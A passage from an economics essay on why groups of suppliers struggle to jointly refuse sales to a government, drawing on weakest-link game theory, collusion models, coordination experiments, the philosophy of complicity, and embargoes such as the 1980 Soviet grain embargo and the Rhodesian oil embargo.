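Suppliers do not all value denial equally. Varian finds that the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines the outcome under summation and best-shot, while the member with the lowest ratio determines it under weakest-link.

In the supplier game, the last supplier to refuse loses 6 from the lost contract and the retaliation. Suppose five suppliers value denial at 40, 20, 12, 8 and 4. If denial were a best-shot good, the supplier that values it at 40 could secure it alone. Under weakest-link, all five must refuse, and denial fails because the supplier that values it at 4 would lose 6 by refusing, so it sells. Denial would still fail if the other four valued it twice as much.

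The supplier with the lowest ratio may still care a good deal about denial. A firm close to bankruptcy might value denial at 20 and the contract at 30. With retaliation included, refusing costs it 31, so its ratio is about 0.65, slightly lower than that of the supplier that values denial at 4. Predicting which supplier will defect therefore requires knowing how badly each one needs the money as well as how strongly it objects.

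Once the other four suppliers know that one will sell, each gets 2 from selling and −1 from refusing, so they all sell, including the one that values denial at 40. An outsider who saw five firms competing for the contract might conclude that none of them minded the government having the technology, even though four would have refused if they could have relied on the fifth to do the same.

Deciding in turn, which might have helped the islanders with their dikes, can also solve part of this problem. In Varian's model it always leads to the best equilibrium, and five suppliers that all have v = 8 would also reach their best equilibrium. If the first four have refused, the fifth gets 7 by refusing and 5 by selling, so it refuses. The fourth can foresee this and also refuses, as do the first three by the same reasoning. But the argument requires refusals to be final. A supplier that refuses in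 January can usually still sell in June, whereas a sale may be impossible to take back. Deciding in turn also makes no difference if even one supplier has a v below 6, because that supplier will sell whenever its turn comes.

Suppliers also seldom know exactly how the others weigh costs and benefits. Barbieri and Malueg (2011) study this problem in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function*. They begin with two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, which will look for them where they are least guarded. Each country knows its own cost of effort but has only a general idea of the other's.

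A party that spends more on guarding its stocks wastes the extra money unless everyone else guards theirs at least as well. It therefore spends more only while the benefit of additional effort, multiplied by the chance that all the others will match it, covers the cost. Since everyone does this, the shared level of protection usually ends up lower than even the party with the highest cost would have preferred. They could have reached that party's preferred level if they had known each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg prove that every equilibrium is inefficient.

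In one of their examples, each party would choose a level of 1 if effort were free, and the expected level of the good is 1 minus the product of the number of parties and their average cost. The table assumes an average cost of 0.1, with most parties' costs close to zero and a few much higher. It compares the expected level with the level the same parties would reach in the best equilibrium if they knew one another's costs.

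| Parties | Costs private | Costs known to all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Ignorance does little damage when there are only two parties, but it prevents a group of nine from achieving most of what it could have, even though no party is less willing.

Talking helps in this model if the parties can state their exact costs. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because a party that overstated its cost would reduce the good below the level it wanted, and one that understated it would gain nothing. If the parties can report only that their costs tend to be low or high, everyone wants to report low costs, because the others will then contribute more.

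Suppliers cannot rely on the same solution. A supplier that means to refuse wants its rivals to refuse too, and so does one that means to sell, because it will earn 5 instead of 2 if they do. Both have reason to promise that they will refuse, so the promise alone gives the others little information.

### Future losses against one contract

A government usually buys more than once, so suppliers have something to lose by selling now. Economists have studied this mostly in firms that keep prices high by mutual understanding. Any one of them could take the whole market by charging slightly less, just as any supplier could break a refusal by selling. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that such an understanding lasts only if a firm that undercuts the others would lose more in later profits than it gains at once.

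Whether a firm gains more by cheating or by keeping to the high price depends on the *discount factor*, written δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Patient firms have a δ close to 1. If n identical firms share the market equally and cheating brings permanent price competition, each keeps to the high price when δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

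The same reasoning works for the supplier game with v = 5, which is a prisoners' dilemma if played once. If all the suppliers refuse every contract until one sells, and then all sell every time, a supplier that breaks the refusal earns 5 instead of 4 now, but 2 instead of 4 on each later contract. It will therefore hold back if δ is at least one third. With v = 4, it gains 2 now and loses 1 on each later contract, so δ must be at least two thirds. With v = 3, repetition doesn't deter a supplier from selling, because a future in which everyone sells is no worse for it than one in which everyone refuses.

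Suppliers do not need more patience to keep refusing when there are more of them, because each one gets the full benefit of denial. Firms that fix prices do need more patience as their number grows, because they have to divide the profits. A larger group of suppliers is still more likely to include an impatient one, and a single supplier willing to sell is enough to defeat the refusal.

Price-fixing firms can also keep an impatient member loyal by giving it more of the market. For example, if two of three firms have a δ of 0.9, they could let the third have as much as 80 per cent of sales, and it would then stay loyal even with a δ of 0.2. A group that refuses to sell has no sales to hand over, so it would have to compensate the impatient member in some other way.

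Repeated dealings do less to deter a supplier from selling when contracts are rare or unusually large. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that if two price-fixing firms compete only once every T years, the yearly discount factor they need rises from 0.5 to (1/2)^(1/T). For a contract every ten years, this is about 0.93. In terms of interest rates, the firms would keep to the high price at any rate up to 100 per cent a year if they competed annually, but only up to about 7 per cent if they competed once a decade. In the supplier game with v = 5, moving from yearly contracts to one every ten years raises the required discount factor, δ, from 0.33 to 0.90. An unusually large contract also raises it. If today's contract is five times the normal size and multiplies every payoff by five, the supplier gains 5 by selling and still loses only 2 on each later contract, so the required δ rises from 0.33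 to 0.71 even if contracts come up every year.

Secrecy has the same effect as a long gap between contracts, because suppliers cannot respond to a sale they have not noticed. If a supplier can hide its sales for three contracts, the threshold rises to 0.69. Even if suppliers learn that the government has the technology, they may not be able to tell whether one of them sold it or the government built it. Firms in one of the price-fixing models face a similar problem. A firm that suddenly sells nothing cannot tell whether a rival has undercut it or demand has collapsed, so to deter cheating, the firms must sometimes start a price war when nobody has cheated.

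Repeated interaction among suppliers does least to deter a sale when one sale gives the government the capability permanently. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a similar problem with factories. Once a firm has built a large plant, its rivals cannot reverse the decision, so firms cannot sustain an agreement to limit capacity in a market that is not growing and where plants do not wear out. If a government can copy what it buys, its suppliers are in much the same position. They cannot punish the seller by ending the denial, because the sale has already ended it.

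The other suppliers might still be able to punish a supplier that sells by retaliating in other markets. Suppose two firms have one market to themselves and share another with a third firm. In the shared market alone, all three would need a discount factor δ of at least two thirds to keep prices high. Because the two firms can also punish each other in the first market, they can give the third firm a larger share of the second, and a δ of 0.6 is then enough. Suppliers that do a lot of other business with one another may similarly have reasons to refuse that don't depend on the government's next contract.

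### How a buyer plays sellers off against each other

The government can also change the payoffs, and it needs to do so for only one supplier. With v = 8, a supplier that is certain its rivals will refuse gets 7 by refusing and 5 by selling, so an extra payment of slightly more than 2 makes selling the better choice. If there are five suppliers, the sale deprives the other four of denial worth 8 to each of them, or 32 in total.

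A supplier needs less extra payment to sell if it doubts that its rivals will keep refusing. The payment is 5π − 3, where π is the probability it assigns to their continued refusal, so it needs 1.5 at 90 per cent, 0.5 at 70 per cent and nothing at 60 per cent. A government therefore has good reason to negotiate with each supplier separately and to hint that another is about to sign, especially if the suppliers cannot check.

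A threat of retaliation affects the supplier's choice as much as a payment of the same size. If the government raises the threatened loss from 1 to 2, the required π rises from 0.6 to 0.8. At a loss of 3, even a supplier that is certain its rivals will refuse no longer gains by refusing. Unlike a payment, a threat that works may cost the government nothing, because the government never has to carry it out.

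The size and timing of orders give a large buyer another advantage. Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, describes how the five American producers of the antibiotic tetracycline settled into identical bids of about $19.19 a bottle for the Veterans Administration in 1955 and 1956. Its largest order was for 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the agency that bought medicines for the armed forces placed its first order, for 94,000. Two firms bid the usual price and Bristol-Myers bid $18.97, but Lederle bid $11.00. Ivaldi and colleagues mention the American government's bulk buying of vaccines as a deliberate use of the same temptation to undercut rivals on a large order.

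In Snyder's model, a buyer can save up orders and offer them all at once, which gives each seller more to gain by undercutting the rest. Sellers who foresee this lower their prices in advance, so the buyer never has to wait. If the buyer loses little enough by waiting, the sellers cannot charge the full monopoly price, however patient they are. Larger buyers pay less, and when two buyers merge, all the others pay less too. *Coordination in the Fight Against Collusion* (Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that a central purchasing authority may deter collusion when separate buyers would not. *Collusive Market Allocations*, also by Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues, includes buying everything at the same time among a buyer's defences. A government that wanted to break a refusal could combine the orders of several ministries.

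These studies concern sellers that want a high price, while a refusing supplier wants no sale. But saved-up orders may be even more dangerous to a refusal, because a government that cannot buy accumulates them without trying. Suppose it wants one system a year, and an unfilled order loses a tenth of its value with each year of delay. After one missed year, its two outstanding orders are worth 1.9 times a single new one, and if the refusal continues, the total approaches ten times that value. If the seller's earnings rise in proportion, a lone seller would earn 9.5 instead of 5 after the first missed year. With v = 8, refusing brings only 7, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoners' dilemma. The refusal could last only if denial also became more valuable to the suppliers as the orders accumulated.

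Once one supplier sells, the others can raise their payoff from −1 to 2 by selling too, which limits the government's advantage. If they can follow quickly, the first seller's payoff soon falls from 5 to 2. A supplier with v = 5 that foresees this has little reason to give up the 4 it gets while everyone refuses. The government can remove that worry by offering a long exclusive contract, so that the first seller keeps its 5 even after its rivals decide to sell.

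## What experiments show about groups that need everyone

A supplier deciding whether to refuse needs to know how likely its rivals are to refuse too. We can calculate from theory how high that likelihood must be to justify refusing, but not how high it usually is. Since the 1980s, economists have studied similar situations by having people, mostly students, play games for money.

Harrison and Hirshleifer compared the three aggregation rules in two-player games. When the players moved in turn, so that the second could see the first's choice, they behaved much as theory predicted under all three rules. When they chose at the same time, they made only some progress towards the theoretical ideal. The support for Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest-link groups is therefore strongest for pairs in which one person can see what the other has done.

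### Large groups and fixed pairs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested much larger groups in what economists now call the minimum-effort game. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. The experimenters then announced the lowest effort and the group played again. The table gives some of the payoffs in dollars.

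| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30 and nobody can gain by changing. Yet by the tenth round 72 per cent of the students were choosing an effort of 1, the most common choice in every group.

The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent chose 7 at once, and 96 per cent were choosing it by the fifth round. When effort again cost 10 cents a unit, 84 per cent were choosing 1 within five rounds.

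The same students did far better in pairs. With a fixed partner, 90 per cent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds, although the payoffs were the same as in the large groups. With a new partner each round, their choices showed no clear trend. Crawford suggests that only the players in fixed pairs were trying to influence what their partner would do next.

Group size matters here for the same reason as in the supplier game. For a player choosing only between efforts of 7 and 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile if there is at least a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will choose it too. In a group of two, the other player must therefore be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, but in a group of 15, each of the other 14 must be about 95 per cent likely to do so.

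Crawford explains the collapse as a learning process. If one member of a large group lowers their effort to 1, then 1 becomes the best choice for everyone else, so the good equilibrium survives only if nobody departs from it. In a related game, groups of nine earned money according to their median effort instead of their lowest. One careless player could not pull the median down, and those groups mostly stayed at their first-round median.

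### Excluding, growing and promising

A group might try to improve its weakest member by threatening to exclude it. Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Excludability* with 272 economics students in fixed teams of four, who played ten rounds and then an unannounced ten more. A team's output was the average, lowest or highest of its four contributions, depending on the rule. Players kept whatever they did not contribute, and each received twice the team's output. But in some teams the lowest contributor got no share of the output, and in others the remaining members also divided that player's lost share. The table shows output as a percentage of the maximum.

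| Output depends on | No exclusion | Lowest contributor excluded | Others also divide the lost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31 | 88 | 97 |
| Lowest contribution | 13 | 26 | 61 |
| Highest contribution | 79 | 100 | 100 |

Without exclusion, players contributed 31 per cent of their money under the average rule, 22 per cent under weakest-link and 35 per cent under best-shot. Output varied much more than contributions, and was six times as high under best-shot as under weakest-link. Supplying a government is a best-shot task and denying it supply is a weakest-link task, so equally half-hearted groups would be quite good at supplying and very bad at refusing.

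Exclusion alone made no statistically significant difference to weakest-link output, because the excluded player's low contribution still set the output for the whole team. Similarly, suppliers can expel a firm from their association for selling, but the government still has what it bought. Croson and colleagues mention another weakest-link experiment, in which people could choose whom to play with and exclusion worked very well. In that experiment, the players who were left out no longer affected the others' results, whereas a supplier that nobody will deal with can still sell to the government.

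Small groups do not always sustain high contributions either. Goeree and Holt ran coordination games with two and three players. Croson and colleagues note that contributions in Goeree and Holt's minimum-effort games ended at only about 20 to 30 per cent of the endowment when effort was expensive.

One way to get a large group to cooperate is to start with a small one. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, added newcomers to small groups and made sure they knew the group's history. Some of these groups coordinated efficiently after they had grown large, which groups that started large never did, but cooperation eventually collapsed in many of the grown groups. Suppliers probably could not copy this method, because a small group in the laboratory benefits from its own cooperation right away, while two of five suppliers who agree to refuse achieve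 nothing if the other three still sell.

Promises look more useful. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (*One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, 2024) put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens, worth €6 in total. Every token contributed earned each member 5 cents, but everyone lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. The threshold was at least 15 tokens from each member under the weakest-link rule, or 150 tokens from the whole group under the summation rule. Other groups knew only that the threshold lay between 10 and 20 tokens each, or between 100 and 200 in total.

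All the students played once without communicating. They then joined new groups and played again, after everyone had announced how much they intended to give. These pledges were not binding. The table shows the average percentage chance of reaching the threshold.

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link, known threshold | 30 | 90 |
| Weakest-link, uncertain threshold | 2 | 15 |
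| Summation, known threshold | 30 | 60 |
| Summation, uncertain threshold | 37 | 50 |

With pledges and a known threshold, 99 of the 100 weakest-link players gave at least 15 tokens. The other gave 10, and that player's group failed.

When the threshold was uncertain, weakest-link players gave about as much on average as when it was known. But 5 per cent of them gave nothing, and four of the ten groups had at least one member who gave too little to meet any possible threshold. Under summation, where contributions are added together, other members could make up the shortfall.

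Suppliers know the threshold when the question is whether to sell, since all must refuse, but they are less likely to know it when they limit what they sell rather than refuse outright. If five firms each agree to sell only a weakened product, none can be sure how weak it has to be.

The high success rate with pledges probably overstates how often suppliers would succeed. A player who gave 15 tokens instead of none lost only €2.75 after the return on them, and could avoid a loss of €15. Giving was therefore worthwhile if the other nine were at least 18 per cent likely to give enough. In the supplier game of the previous section, a firm would have to value denial at about 19, nearly four times what a lone seller earns, for refusing to be worthwhile at the same likelihood.

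A player who believed the others' pledges also did best by keeping his own, and 77 per cent of those facing a known weakest-link threshold gave exactly what they had promised. But a supplier that values denial at less than 6 would do best by promising to refuse and then selling. In an earlier summation experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, students facing an uncertain threshold gave only about half of what they had pledged. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that those players may have learned from five practice rounds how little the pledges meant.

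### Someone else will do it anyway

A sale may also harm people who have no part in the decision. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, looked at how people treat outsiders when one willing person is enough to cause the harm. Falk and Szech (2017), in the working paper of the same name, give the details. They offered 124 people in Bonn a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse, after showing them a video of mice dying by gas. Another 128 people chose in groups of eight. Each could take €10 regardless of what the others did, but if even one of them took it, all eight of the group's mice would die. (The mice were left over from laboratory breeding and would all have died without the experiment, but the participants learned this only afterwards.)

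Of the people who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money. In the groups, 58.6 per cent did, and all 16 groups killed their mice. This higher rate contributed very little to the outcome. If people in groups had taken the money at the same rate as people deciding alone, all eight members of a group would have refused less than 1 per cent of the time, and all members of a group of three only 16 per cent of the time.

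People who thought their choice could make a difference were less likely to take the money. Of the 17 who expected nobody else in their group to take it, only one did. Across the groups, each increase of 10 percentage points in someone's estimate of the chance that they were pivotal went with an 8.4-point fall in the chance that they took the money. The belief may not have caused the choice, because people who wanted the money might have persuaded themselves that somebody else would take it. To check for this, Falk and Szech paid outsiders to predict the results of a similar experiment with donations, and the outsiders' estimates were close to the participants'.

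In that second experiment, each person could either keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 per cent of people kept the money. In groups of eight, where one person keeping the money destroyed the whole group's donation of €120, 58.3 per cent kept it, and none of the 15 groups donated anything. When members of a group chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1 per cent kept the money, and only two of 30 groups made their donation.

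The sequential groups resemble a market in which suppliers can watch one another. Among participants choosing while the donation was still intact, 32 per cent kept the money, compared with about 95 per cent of those choosing after somebody had destroyed it. Moving in turn helped much less here than it had for Harrison and Hirshleifer's pairs, because each group had eight chances to include someone who would keep the money whatever the others did.

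When participants played a second time, after hearing what had happened to their group's donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the simultaneous groups and 14.2 points in the sequential ones, but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Given how people actually chose, a member of a simultaneous group had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being pivotal, and nearly everyone had overestimated that chance. Falk and Szech expect that more accurate beliefs would have made behaviour even more selfish.

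In markets, economists call this reasoning the *replacement excuse*. Falk and Szech credit Joel Sobel with the point that traders may accept a deal they consider unfair because somebody else would otherwise make it. They also cite Boris Johnson, who as Britain's foreign secretary in October 2016 opposed a motion to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia over alleged war crimes in Yemen. He argued that other Western countries with fewer scruples about humanitarian law would rapidly take Britain's place.

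In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir found that people excused a selfish act by saying someone else would do it anyway only when there was no clear social norm against the act. If that holds for firms, a widely shared view that a particular sale is wrong could restrain suppliers even when each expects a rival to sell.

### Glover's argument and the replies

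In his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title. Applied to suppliers, the argument starts from the view that a sale is wrong only because of its consequences. If one firm refuses, another sells and the government does what it would have done anyway. The refusal therefore prevents no harm, and the firm's owners and workers lose a contract. On this view, refusing is pointless and may even be wrong.

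Glover thought consequences mattered but that people used the argument far too freely. In his best-known example, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. This counters a firm that sells 40 of 100 armoured vehicles and says its share hardly matters. It is less useful against a firm whose rival would have supplied all 100, because the firm's refusal would not have reduced the number of vehicles supplied.

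One reply to the firm in that position is that selling would make it complicit. It would be taking part in what the government does, and would share responsibility even if another firm would have sold instead. Derek Parfit made the related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If five firms are all eager to sell, each can truthfully say that its own refusal would change nothing, so without Parfit's principle none of them would have done anything wrong.

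Complicity is harder to apply when the replacement would be worse. Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If he turns it down, a keener colleague will take it and advance the work faster. Williams thought that George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Critics see this as putting one's own moral purity ahead of the victims. Johnson's argument about Saudi Arabia has the same form, and it depends on whether the replacement really would behave worse. Falk and Szech suspect that such claims are often just excuses, and their own participants became more selfish even though they couldn't claim that a replacement would behave worse.

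Another reply is that suppliers seldom know they will make no difference. Take the supplier game with five firms that each value denial at 8. If a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other four will all refuse, it still expects to earn 2.5 more by selling than by refusing. But its sale also has a 10 per cent chance of depriving the other four of denial worth 32 in total, an expected loss of 3.2. So a sale can do more harm than good even when the seller has only a small chance of being pivotal. The reply weakens as that chance approaches zero, as it did in Falk and Szech's groups, and fails once a rival has delivered.

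Refusing can also affect what others choose. *When Small Acts Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) models how a public act spreads through a network. Its effect depends on how many people each act reaches, how noticeable it remains as it spreads and how likely people are to follow it. The effect levels off if the product of these three numbers is below 1 and keeps multiplying if it is above 1. If a refusal reaches four firms, half of them notice it and a quarter of those follow, the product is 0.5. If each new refusal has the same effect, the chain approaches two refusals in total, including the first. That is not enough where denying supply takes five refusals, although a refusal might also influence customers, employees or legislators.

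The donation experiment offers only modest support for this reply. People who chose first, or who had seen only generous choices, kept the money 32 per cent of the time, compared with 39.7 per cent for people deciding alone. They may have been following an example, or may have realised that their own choice now mattered more.

Complicity is the only one of these replies that still applies when a rival has certainly supplied everything the government wants and nobody else is watching. It gives the firm a reason not to take part, without implying that the government will be left unsupplied.

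### From students to suppliers

The experiments are most informative about the effects of the aggregation rule and group size, because neither effect depends on whether the players are students or manufacturers.

Suppliers have some advantages over the students. There may be only two or three of them, they often know each other well, and they meet again in other markets. This makes them more like the fixed pairs, who did well, than the groups of 15. Firms also decide through committees and managers rather than as individuals, which may help. *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, a large experimental study, found that teams coordinated better than individuals.

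The effect of the difference in stakes is harder to judge. In the minimum-effort game, a student could earn between about $6 and $35 over two hours. A defence contract may decide whether a company survives, so its managers have more reason both to think carefully and to take the money. They also answer to shareholders, who may object to lost revenue more than a student would.

The coordination games also left out the main temptation that suppliers face, which is the gain from being the only one to sell. A student who chose 1 while all the others chose 7 earned $0.70, the same as if everyone had chosen 1. The large groups collapsed even without this temptation, which suggests that a large group of suppliers would find it harder still to hold together. The fixed pairs didn't face it either, so their success is weaker evidence that two suppliers would succeed.

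Students in these games could also choose a low effort in one round and a higher one in the next, so pairs that started badly could recover, whereas a single sale can end a denial for good. Nobody in the games was trying to break up the group by offering one member a better price.

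## Sanctions that another supplier undid

In January 1980 the Soviet Union broke up a group of grain exporters by paying above the market price for one member's crop. The Soviets needed other sellers because President Jimmy Carter had just restricted American grain sales over their invasion of Afghanistan.

### Grain for the Soviet Union

Under a 1975 agreement, the Soviet Union could buy up to 8 million tonnes of American grain a year without special permission. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, the US Department of Agriculture approved another 17 million tonnes in October 1979, for the year ending in September 1980. Carter blocked the 17 million but let the 8 million go ahead, so even the United States refused only about two thirds of what it had been ready to sell.

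According to the political scientist Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), the other exporters, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community, met eight days after Carter's announcement and pledged to limit their own sales. Argentina was the most reluctant, and went along because it believed the others wanted sanctions. Within days the Soviets offered it 25 per cent more than the market price. Argentina's agriculture minister then announced that the country would not take part, and in April it signed a deal guaranteeing the Soviet Union grain for five years. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too.

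This is much like the stag hunt described earlier. The Soviets had to win over only the least committed exporter, and the American refusal had made that exporter's grain worth more to them. The CIA's *USSR*, a declassified secret assessment, states more bluntly that Argentina refused to cooperate and that only the United States actually cut its exports. Argentina was a defector whether it broke a promise or never really made one, and its grain was just as useful to the Soviets in either case.

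*Backfilling* occurs when another supplier replaces the goods that a refusing supplier withholds. The CIA found that the Soviets had replaced half of the missing 17 million tonnes by the end of September 1980. Drezner reports that their total grain imports for 1980 were nevertheless a record 31 million tonnes. Both figures can be right because the Soviets had contracted for more American grain that year than ever before, so even record imports could fall short of what they had planned.

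The shortfall of about 8.5 million tonnes suggests that capacity limits mattered, as with the armoured vehicles in the earlier example. The other exporters had limited grain to spare in one season. Even so, Zeimetz's 1987 US Department of Agriculture report, *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock, which ate much of the imported grain. The Soviets had stocks to draw on and could buy meat and oilseeds abroad as well as grain.

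The Soviet Union paid a premium for some of its grain, but Americans bore much of the loss. J. B. Penn, who headed economic research at the Department of Agriculture in 1980, recalls in Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* that American prices "just tanked". The department took over private exporters' sales contracts, which moved part of the loss to taxpayers. Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office in 1981, but the American share of the Soviet market did not recover. Zeimetz attributes this partly to uncertainty over the long-term grain agreement, and later to tougher competition and more price-conscious Soviet buyers.

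The longer-term damage is harder to attribute to this embargo alone. FERN, an American news service on food and farming, reports a finding by four university economists that US corn and wheat exports never really regained their earlier volumes. In their study, published in farmdoc daily (2018), the economists note that the United States had already restricted farm exports in 1973, 1974 and 1975. They think the four episodes together probably did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. If so, repeated refusals may lead a supplier's customers to buy elsewhere, making its later refusals less effective.

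### Oil for Rhodesia

The oil embargo on Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, lasted longer than the 15-month grain embargo, and most exporters supported it more firmly. In November 1965 Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain to avoid majority rule. Britain banned oil sales to it the next month, and a year later the United Nations Security Council made an oil embargo compulsory for all members. Rhodesia had no oil wells and no coast, but two of its neighbours ignored the embargo: South Africa, and Mozambique, which Portugal ruled until 1975.

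Before the embargo, tankers brought crude oil to the port of Beira in Mozambique, and a pipeline took it to a refinery just inside Rhodesia. In April 1966 the Security Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira, by force if necessary. The Royal Navy patrolled the approaches for nine years, and the pipeline stayed shut. Tankers instead took refined products to Lourenço Marques, now Maputo, farther down the coast, and trains carried them on to Rhodesia. More came by road from South Africa. After independent Mozambique closed the border in 1976, Rhodesia got its oil through South Africa alone until the embargo ended with a political settlement in December 1979.

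Rhodesians put up with petrol rationing and paid for longer supply routes, but in 14 years the embargo never stopped the flow of oil. Near-universal support for the embargo made little difference because one willing neighbour with access to the world oil market was enough to keep Rhodesia supplied.

Some of the refusals were not genuine either. In 1978 a British government inquiry led by the lawyer Thomas Bingham reported that subsidiaries of Shell and BP, in which the British government held a large stake in the latter, had supplied Rhodesia through South African intermediaries. For several years the French company Total delivered oil to Rhodesia and received an equal amount from Shell and BP in South Africa, so the British companies could say that none of their oil was reaching Rhodesia. A supplier can therefore refuse a customer and still help it by replacing the oil or other goods that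 a rival sends.

### Coal from the Donbas

In 2017 Ukraine imposed a blockade and then undermined it. The Donbas region in eastern Ukraine contains almost all of the country's anthracite, a hard coal, and many Ukrainian power stations could burn no other kind. Separatists took control of the mines in 2014, but Ukraine went on trading with them. *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions* (Fisman, Marcolongo and Wu, 2025) describes how that changed. Ukrainian veterans began blocking the railways to the Donbas in December 2016. The government at first opposed them because it feared an energy shortage, but their cause was popular, and in March 2017 the government banned the trade.

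The government hoped to replace the coal with South African imports, but these were expensive and hard to contract for, and Ukraine's ports could not handle enough of them. Converting the power stations to burn other coal would have taken at least a year and a half.

Russia, which borders the Donbas, had not joined the blockade. Fisman and colleagues compare the two countries' reports of their trade with each other. After the blockade began, Russia's reported imports of Ukrainian anthracite rose about threefold relative to other countries' imports, while Ukraine reported selling Russia none. The coal was almost certainly coming from the mines that Ukraine no longer controlled. At the same time, Ukraine began to import large amounts of Russian anthracite, having bought almost none before. By the end of 2017 it had lifted its own sanctions on Russian anthracite suppliers.

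Ukraine was probably buying back Donbas coal, since Russia's anthracite mines near the border were largely exhausted and most of the others were in Siberia. Nobody can be certain, because hardly anyone tested where the shipments came from. Even if every tonne had come from Siberia, Donbas coal would have replaced it in the Russian market, much as Shell and BP's oil replaced Total's.

Judging by prices, Russian traders gained from the blockade. They paid the Donbas mines less than the world price, and the gap widened after the blockade. They sold to Ukraine at about the world price, perhaps because Ukraine could still have bought elsewhere. Fisman and colleagues estimate that the traders' gain from underpriced coal rose by more than $12 million a month. Low transport or mining costs might explain part of the gap, but other countries had paid more for Ukrainian anthracite, which suggests that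 the traders had bargaining power. By one estimate, Ukraine lost 1 per cent of GDP or more. In the Donbas, some mines closed and the rest halved wages.

### Denial and cost

The Donbas mines kept a buyer throughout, but it was the only one left and could pay them less. Similarly, the Soviet Union got its Argentine grain, but at a 25 per cent premium. Sanctions can therefore hurt a target even when they deny it nothing, and people who restrict trade may want either result. Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom because they wanted to keep certain technologies out of Soviet hands. A government that wants to punish an invader, or make it reconsider, may be satisfied if the invader has to pay more.

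Denial follows the weakest-link rule, but each refusal adds to the buyer's costs. In the earlier market, the price is 12 minus the total shipped, and each unit costs 3 to supply. Suppose this market has five identical suppliers, each shipping the most profitable amount given what the others ship. The table shows what happens as they refuse one by one. The buyer's gain from trade is what the goods are worth to it minus what it pays.

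| Suppliers refusing | Units shipped | Price | Buyer's gain lost | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 4.50 | 0% | No |
| 1 | 7.2 | 4.80 | 8% | No |
| 2 | 6.75 | 5.25 | 19% | No |
| 3 | 6 | 6.00 | 36% | No |
| 4 | 4.5 | 7.50 | 64% | No |
| 5 | 0 | – | 100% | Yes |

The first four refusals achieve nothing if the aim is to deny the buyer supply, but almost two thirds of the possible effect if the aim is to impose a cost. A single defector can reduce that cost but not cancel it, so the case is closer to summation than to weakest-link. It is not pure summation, because each supplier that leaves makes the buyer more dependent on those that remain. The first refusal removes 8 per cent of the buyer's gain and the last removes 36 per cent.

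The first few refusals may do the target no harm if the remaining suppliers can easily produce more. Drezner cites a result from trade theory that when goods are uniform and easy to substitute, only a country with more than half the productive capacity can affect the price. A small wheat exporter that refuses to sell to a large importer is therefore probably making only a symbolic gesture.

### What each extra country adds

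*Brothers in Arms* (Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much each participant added to the coalitions that sanctioned Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. The economists first use trade data to estimate how much the sanctions raised the cost of trading with each target. They then put those costs into a model of the world economy with 141 countries or regions and 65 sectors, and vary which countries take part. The table shows the resulting loss of economic welfare in the target country, which is roughly the fall in what its people can afford to consume.

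| | Actual coalition | Every country |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, actual measures | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Iran, complete embargo | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| Russia, actual measures | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Russia, complete embargo | 8.8% | 15.2% |

With the measures actually used, the coalition against Iran imposed 39 per cent of the loss that the whole world could have imposed, and the coalition against Russia imposed 58 per cent. Under the weakest-link rule, both figures would have been zero.

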